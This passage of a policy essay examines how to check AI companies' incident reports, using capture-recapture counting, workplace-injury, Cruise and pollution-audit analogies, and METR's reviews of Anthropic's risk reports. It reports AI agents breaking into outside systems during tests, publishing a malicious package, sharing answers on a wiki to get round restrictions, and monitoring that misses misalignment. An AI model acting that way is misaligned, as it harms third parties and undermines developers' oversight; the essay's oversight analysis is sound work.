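That range assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice, a dramatic incident tends to get onto every list and a dull one onto none. Imagine that there were really 225 incidents, 15 of them prominent:

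| | True number | Company's list | Outside list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 15 | 12 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Obscure | 210 | 28 | 18 | 2.4 |
| All | 225 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same list sizes and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 100, less than half the true total. The 12 prominent incidents on each list make the lists look far more complete than they are.

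Applying the formula to each group separately gives the right answers, 15 and 210. But this requires a good way to sort incidents by prominence, and it relies on very small overlaps. The estimate for the obscure group would be 252 if two of its incidents were on both lists, but 168 if three were.

Copying causes the same kind of error. Suppose eight of the 12 shared incidents are on the outside list only because the company announced them and newspapers repeated the announcement. The outsiders found 22 incidents independently, four of which were also on the company's list. The estimate becomes 40 × 22 ÷ 4 = 220.

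The formula can also give far too high a total. This happens if a journalist collects only incidents that companies tried to hide, because that list will barely overlap with the companies' own. A third list helps detect such errors, because an analyst can check whether two of the lists overlap more, or less, than their overlaps with the third would suggest.

Adding more lists doesn't help count incidents that could never appear on any of them. If a model deceives its developer during internal use and harms nobody outside the company, a list compiled from newspapers will almost certainly miss it. An estimate based on such lists therefore leaves out most incidents of this kind.

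### Deciding whether two records describe one event

The formula is sensitive to mistakes in matching. If the analyst recognises only nine of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. If the analyst finds all 12 but also wrongly matches three pairs of unrelated records, the estimate falls to 80. Both lists therefore need to cover the same companies and period, use the same definition, and describe dates, models and victims in enough detail to tell similar incidents apart.

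The lists also need to count the same unit. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The three incidents involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to a passage quoted in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026). In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). A list of incidents would have three entries, a list of test runs would have six, and a list of affected systems would have at least 15.

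Outsiders will not be able to match incidents using California's anonymised totals, but officials could. The emergency office receives reports from developers and the public, the attorney general receives reports from whistleblowers, and the statute allows both to pass reports to appropriate state agencies, where the lists could be compared. However, the definition of an incident is so narrow that there may be too few for an estimate.

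### Workplace injuries

American employers keep logs of workplace injuries, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers each year to produce national figures. An employer with a bad record may face inspections and lose contracts, so it has an incentive to leave injuries out of its log.

*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) matched the survey's Michigan records for 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims and other state and federal records. The survey had missed 61 per cent of the injuries and illnesses identified in these sources. Using capture-recapture to estimate the cases missing from every source raised the figure to 68 per cent. Together, the two percentages imply that all the sources combined still missed nearly a fifth of the cases.

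Some of that gap may come from differences in definition and from records that the researchers failed to match, both of which make an undercount look worse. But another bias makes the capture-recapture estimate too low. The same person in a personnel office often fills in the injury log and handles the compensation claim, so an injury missing from one is more likely to be missing from the other.

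Hospital records don't depend on employers to report injuries. *Multisource Surveillance System for Work-Related Burns* (Kica and Rosenman, 2012) combined them with compensation claims and other sources and found 1,461 work-related burns in Michigan in 2009, compared with the official survey's estimate of 450.

Even doctors aren't entirely independent. For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers, and more than half said company officials had pressed them to play down injuries.

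Since 2015, most employers have had to report any work-related amputation or hospital admission to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within 24 hours. After the first year, the agency compared the reports with compensation claims and estimated that employers might have failed to report half or more of these severe injuries. AI developers required to report serious incidents could underreport them to a similar extent, particularly while the requirement is new.

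### Cruise and reports that leave out the worst part

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. This requirement is probably the closest parallel to incident reporting by AI companies, since a few developers hold nearly all the data from the systems involved.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

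California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had also shown the department's officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that Cruise's staff had meant to play the full video but had connection problems, and that the staff hadn't pointed out the dragging to officials.

Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The company's chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and paid penalties to both the department and NHTSA. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

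Capture-recapture would not have detected Cruise's omission. Cruise and the newspapers both reported the crash, so an analyst would have counted a match. To catch an omission like this, somebody has to compare what the two records contain, which regulators could do because the car had filmed the event. For an AI incident, the equivalent of that video is the full log of what the model did, which usually only the developer has.

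Late reports also make early counts too low. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that many of its crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection.

### Outside lists of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects published reports of harm from AI. People submit news articles, and editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that searches the news automatically.

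Both depend on the press, which often depends on the companies. The OECD's entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes an AI-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident and draws on a news article. That article was written because Anthropic had announced the break-ins. An analyst who treated the entry as an independent discovery would be making the copying error described above.

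Victims' own records are much more independent. Hugging Face raised the alarm about the attack on its systems, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record. But victims may not know what attacked them, and unless somebody recognises an AI agent in the traffic, the event will be recorded as an ordinary hack.

Security researchers sometimes find incidents with no obvious victim. In September 2026 a group called Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an obscure German wiki. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, had used the site to share answers during a research task and to get round restrictions. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident and said AI developers lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

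Government testers are another source of incident reports. In a follow-up to its announcement of the break-ins, Anthropic mentioned a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported while testing Claude Mythos 5, but left it for a later assessment. An analyst comparing the institute's list with Anthropic's would therefore need to check whether both were meant to cover tests run by outsiders.

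Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records that nobody else could get. In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that its own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. But court filings arrive months or years after the event, a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and lawsuits cover only harms for which someone can sue.

Whistleblowers are often the only source for an incident that stayed inside a company. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The protections mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed that model weights had been stolen might not qualify.

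Ordinary users can report incidents through California's portal, and New York's law provides for a similar one, according to IRMI. Users see harmful answers that a company may have missed, but they rarely know which version of a model they used, and thousands may report the same fault. They also can't see a model evading its developer's monitoring.

For frontier AI, the most useful sources to compare may be a company's internal incident log and the records of organisations that its models could have harmed, such as hosting companies and cloud providers. Both would contain exact times and network addresses, which make incidents easier to match. Comparing news databases with company announcements takes less work, but will mostly match announcements with news coverage of them.

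### Cathedral and Anthropic

Two records can also differ because the parties disagree about what happened. On 26 October 2026 the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, had got into Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Both companies agree that Cathedral's AI agents got in through other suppliers' business software and reached parts of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems.

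Their accounts, as reported by Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, and 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), differ in emphasis and on some points of fact:

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral had already spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
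| Data | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models | Some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights |
| Conduct | Kept its access to data to a minimum | Didn't fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it did |
| Importance | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

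The two companies' accounts are mostly compatible. The 12 hours could cover only the successful attempt, and the days of failure could have come before it. Each company's description of the data includes things the other's leaves out, so a reader needs both to know what Cathedral reached.

They do contradict each other about Cathedral's conduct. Both companies' activity logs could probably settle that, but they aren't public. Each company also had a reason to present the event in its own way. Cathedral sells security tools, and investors value it at $1.4 billion (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic filed to go public on the day the story appeared.

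The Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He said that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he acknowledged that many companies struggle with this. His assessment supports Cathedral's finding of a weakness, but it doesn't establish whether Cathedral followed the rules.

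It is also unclear how to count the event. Nothing in either account would make it a critical safety incident under SB 53. A security team might record it as one intrusion or as a separate incident for each vulnerable product. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. So Anthropic could say it detected the intrusion itself, while Cathedral could fairly say it revealed the weakness. A reporting rule needs to settle such cases in advance, for example by crediting whichever party has the earlier written record.

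### When a count goes up

A company that starts searching for incidents can look worse because its count rises. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, which had gone undetected earlier in the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). In September it announced a fourth, from January, that its search had missed. Its public count had risen from zero to four in under two months, although all four break-ins happened before the search began.

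The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose a company reports every incident it detects. In one year it has 100 incidents and detects 30 per cent of them, so it reports 30. The next year it has 80 and detects 60 per cent, so it reports 48. Its reported count has risen by 60 per cent even though the number of incidents has fallen by 20 per cent.

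When NHTSA published its first crash figures for driver-assistance systems in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes and Honda for 90. But Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare manufacturers, partly because of this difference and partly because the figures weren't adjusted for how many cars each had on the road or how far they were driven.

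Ratios help to separate better detection from worse safety. In this invented example, reported incidents double from 30 to 60 for two different reasons:

| | Before | After better detection | After more incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Minor | 24 | 54 | 48 |
| Minor per serious | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Found first by outsiders | 12 (40%) | 12 (20%) | 24 (40%) |

Serious incidents are harder to miss, so better detection mostly adds minor ones. A company that reports several serious incidents and hardly any minor ones is probably missing, or leaving out, many minor ones. *States with Low Non-Fatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates and Vice-Versa* (Mendeloff and Burns, 2013) describes a similar pattern in American construction. Deaths are very hard to hide, so the most likely explanation is that some states record a smaller share of their injuries, rather than having fewer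 injuries.

The ratio works only if the definitions of serious and minor incidents stay the same. A company that relabels half of its serious incidents as minor will appear to have improved its detection. Anyone using the ratio should therefore ask for the written definitions and a few examples of borderline incidents.

The share of incidents that outsiders found first is harder for a company to manipulate, because the outsiders have their own records. It fell in the better-detection column because the company found many more incidents before anyone else did. By this measure, OpenAI did badly in both the Hugging Face and German wiki cases, while Anthropic found its four break-ins itself, though only after a rival's disclosure prompted it to look. The share can also be high because a company pays researchers generously to find problems, or low because no outsider is able to look.

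A company could publish the share of outsiders' discoveries that were already on its own list, without revealing what any of the incidents were. In the capture-recapture example this share was 12 of 30, or 40 per cent, the same as the estimated completeness of the company's list.

Counts also need to be adjusted for how much people use a model, and the resulting rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's four break-ins come to about one in 35,000 of the test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The company later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more break-ins, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. The first rate is more informative about how often the test environments failed, because a model can't break into outside systems without an internet connection. The wider search is useful evidence that break-ins elsewhere were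 rare if it would have caught them, but the original search had missed one of the four.

Comparing two incident rates can be misleading if one group's incidents are more likely to be recorded, even when the rates use the same denominator. Robotaxi companies have had to report even minor collisions, but human drivers often don't call the police. Blincoe and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, estimated that police reports miss about 60 per cent of American crashes that damage only property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone. If robotaxis and human drivers had the same number of property-damage crashes per mile, the official records would show two and a half times as many for robotaxis.

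Small counts also vary a lot by chance. Suppose a company reports four incidents one year and eight the next, with the same amount of use. Even if the underlying rate hadn't changed, twelve incidents would split at least that unevenly between the two years about 39 per cent of the time.

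## How auditors, automatic monitors and penalties change what is reported

Most of the checks so far test figures that have already been published. Regulators can also act earlier, by changing who takes the measurement, whether anyone repeats it and the penalty for a false one. It is hard to tell whether such rules work, because reporters with little to hide may be the most willing to accept them, as may have happened with the IMF's data standard. Three studies of air pollution largely avoid this problem. In one, researchers assigned the rules at random. Another compares days before and after a change of monitors, and the third compares days on and off a fixed schedule.

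### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it directly, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 plants. In 233 of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

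- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated a random fifth of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. To learn the true emissions, the researchers had technicians take separate measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when 59 per cent did. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Poor equipment or training can't explain the difference, because auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one.

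The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of punishment once the regulator had accurate readings. Better auditing might have achieved little if the regulator had been unable to punish them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. But the repeated readings probably put auditors who falsified results at serious risk of being caught. If an auditor falsifies five of 50 readings and technicians repeat ten of the 50 at random, there is about a 69 per cent chance that they will repeat at least one false reading.

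### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

After years of self-reported "blue-sky days", the Chinese government introduced automatic monitoring, which made it harder for local officials to alter the readings.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported PM10 just before and just after each city switched to automatic monitors. The air shouldn't get dirtier on the day a city changes its monitors, so a jump in the reported figure suggests that the earlier figures were too low. The method resembles McCrary's test for a jump at a threshold, but uses a date as the threshold.

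Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the old ones had been about 26 per cent too low on average (1 − 1 ÷ 1.35). Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those where pollution had been worse, a pattern that wouldn't be easily explained by new instruments simply giving higher readings than old ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests that the false figures had left people less well protected.

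Automatic monitors make it harder to alter a reading afterwards, but officials or companies can still influence what the monitors measure. The Chinese power stations whose reported improvement didn't show up in satellite data already had automatic monitors.

### Monitoring every sixth day

In the United States, many air-quality monitors take a sample only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the schedule in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that pollution in the monitored areas was about 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days.

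The gap is small, but lighter weekend traffic is unlikely to explain it, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often over time. The gap was larger when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal limit. Cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

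Even if every reading in this case was accurate, the average would be too low because the monitored days weren't typical. Volkswagen's cars produced a much larger error of the same kind.

Local governments can also leave readings out. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether air monitors were more likely to be off on days when the government had forecast bad air and issued a warning. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the researchers found clusters with a similar pattern in at least 14 metropolitan areas.

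### Applying the lessons to AI companies

The Gujarat result shows that an auditor from a separate company isn't necessarily independent. The auditors in both groups worked for separate companies, but they misreported when the factory chose and paid them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be roughly the same as the one that failed in Gujarat. AI evaluators may care more about their reputations than the factory auditors did, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on that.

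A regulator could adopt the practice of repeated readings quite cheaply by having a second evaluator check a random sample of the first one's conclusions, either by working through the same logs or by re-running the same tests. The first evaluator wouldn't know in advance which conclusions the second would check.

For evaluation results, the closest equivalent to an automatic monitor is software that sends the result of every test run to an outside evaluator as soon as the run finishes. The company could then not run a test three times and report only the lowest danger score. It could still lower the score by choosing a weak scaffold, just as a factory can influence what reaches the sensor.

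Companies can prepare for checks they can predict, for example by having more staff read monitoring alerts in the week a reviewer visits. Reviewers can avoid this by picking past dates at random and asking for the complete logs. If a company fails to follow its own monitoring rules on one day in ten, a reviewer who examines 20 random days has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of those days, while a reviewer who announces the days in advance may find none. Missing logs also need an explanation, especially if they cluster around days when something went wrong.

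### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's series of reviews is the most detailed recent example of an outside check on an AI company's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It argued that the models probably didn't have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if misalignment did occur. The report also included Claude's review of this argument, which is hardly independent evidence because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

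Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic left out of the public one, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes, mostly of wording, and METR kept all of its conclusions.

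METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The low estimate is less useful as a guide to later models, because the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable.

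The internal version also contained examples that the public couldn't see. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving the examples out made the public report more reassuring than the full one, and METR noticed this only because it could compare the two. A company can have a good reason to withhold such examples, because describing what its monitoring misses could help someone evade it.

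METR has had different amounts of access for different reviews. For a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small sample and question framing. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, supported it, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

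On 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out, Anthropic announced much broader access for METR. Six METR staff would get company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

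Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, however, and used it heavily in the next assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to tell readers about the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

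Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, according to Brinsa, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording may well be literally true, but "about two, and possibly more" would have given readers a better idea of what the company knew.

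METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low in mid-July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Preparing for a review can itself turn up problems. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it found its fourth break-in because staff were assembling transcripts to send to METR.

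### What a false figure can cost

A company deciding whether to misreport has to consider how likely it is to be caught as well as the penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty

If a false safety result would save a company $20 million and it has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to make lying unprofitable. Damage to the company's reputation counts towards that total, but is harder to predict than a fine.

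American law offers three main ways to punish a false figure:

| Law | Who can act | What they have to show | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A violation by a large developer, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Securities law, for a share offering | The securities regulator, and investors who bought the shares | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors | Investors' losses, up to the price they paid in the offering |
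| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | The FTC | An unfair or deceptive practice | Usually an order to change, with fines if the company breaks it |

California's penalty is small for the companies it covers. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, $1 million would pay for about half an hour, and the penalties for 20 violations would total less than one day's spending. The European Union can impose much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One of the grounds for a fine is giving the Commission incorrect information that it has requested.

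Liability for a share offering can also be far larger. Suppose investors buy $10 billion of shares and later lose 5 per cent because a figure in the offering document was false. Their claims could reach $500 million, and they wouldn't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. This liability may be one reason SpaceX's filing described Colossus 2 more modestly than Musk's post had. But the law protects investors, and an understated danger score might not affect the share price. Investors who sue over other public statements, such as those in a system card, generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

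The FTC's usual penalties are weak for a first offence, but it can force companies to hand over evidence. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Subpoenas raise the chance of detecting misleading claims, which California's law does little to increase, but they are not findings that anyone misled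 the public.

Regulators can also take away permission to operate, as California did with Cruise. An AI developer has no equivalent permit to lose under SB 53.

### Proposals for outside evaluators

Several proposals in late 2026 would give outsiders a formal role. The three congressional ones would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ in who does the evaluating and how much the government can do with the results:

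| Proposal | Who evaluates | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors of large developers | The regulator can block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator's evaluation programme | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government can also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
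| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | The government has to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and auditors, plus evaluators inside the companies | The government can block risky training |

The SAFE AI draft differs most from the old system in Gujarat, because its evaluators would work for the government and wouldn't need the company's approval to keep their jobs. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits. How well those audits work could depend on how auditors get the job. Applying the approach that worked in Gujarat would mean that the regulator assigns licensed auditors at random and pays them from a fund to which all large developers contribute.

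If auditors are licensed, the regulator can withdraw the licence of one who files false reports. Anthropic's draft bill would not require a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

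*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), goes further on access. It commits the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. A follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing part of federal law. Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's work with METR as a voluntary first step, and for now METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

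### Security, cost and capture

Companies worry that evaluators will leak their secrets, and Anthropic's redactions show that it takes this risk seriously even with reviewers it invited. But six evaluators working on company hardware add little to the risk from the many employees who already have access. Secrecy is a better reason to keep evidence from the public than from a regulator. A government evaluator could read the unredacted version of METR's assessment and confirm that the evidence supports the published conclusions, without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

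Embedded evaluators would cost little relative to the largest companies' spending. If six evaluators cost $500,000 each a year, the $3 million total would be less than 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill at its early-2026 rate. Smaller developers would find it harder to pay, which is a reason to exempt them. The federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

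Outside testing of AI models may be limited more by a shortage of qualified people than by a shortage of money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan for private assessors, warns that a requirement to test models before release will work only if the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with only about five leading developers, a government-run service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That seems right for now, though if the government were the only tester, someone else would need to repeat a sample of its tests.

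Other critics fear that the biggest companies will write the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. These are good reasons to check the details of any Anthropic plan, especially who must comply and who picks the evaluator. They are weaker objections to outside evaluation itself, because a company that wanted to protect a flattering safety record would gain more from having no evaluators.

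An evaluator can also become too close to the company it evaluates. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence standards for accountants.

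METR's reviews are some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because METR published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic's evidence when the company could have stopped it. But Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors represent a regulator, though, and a bank can't end their access when it dislikes what they find.
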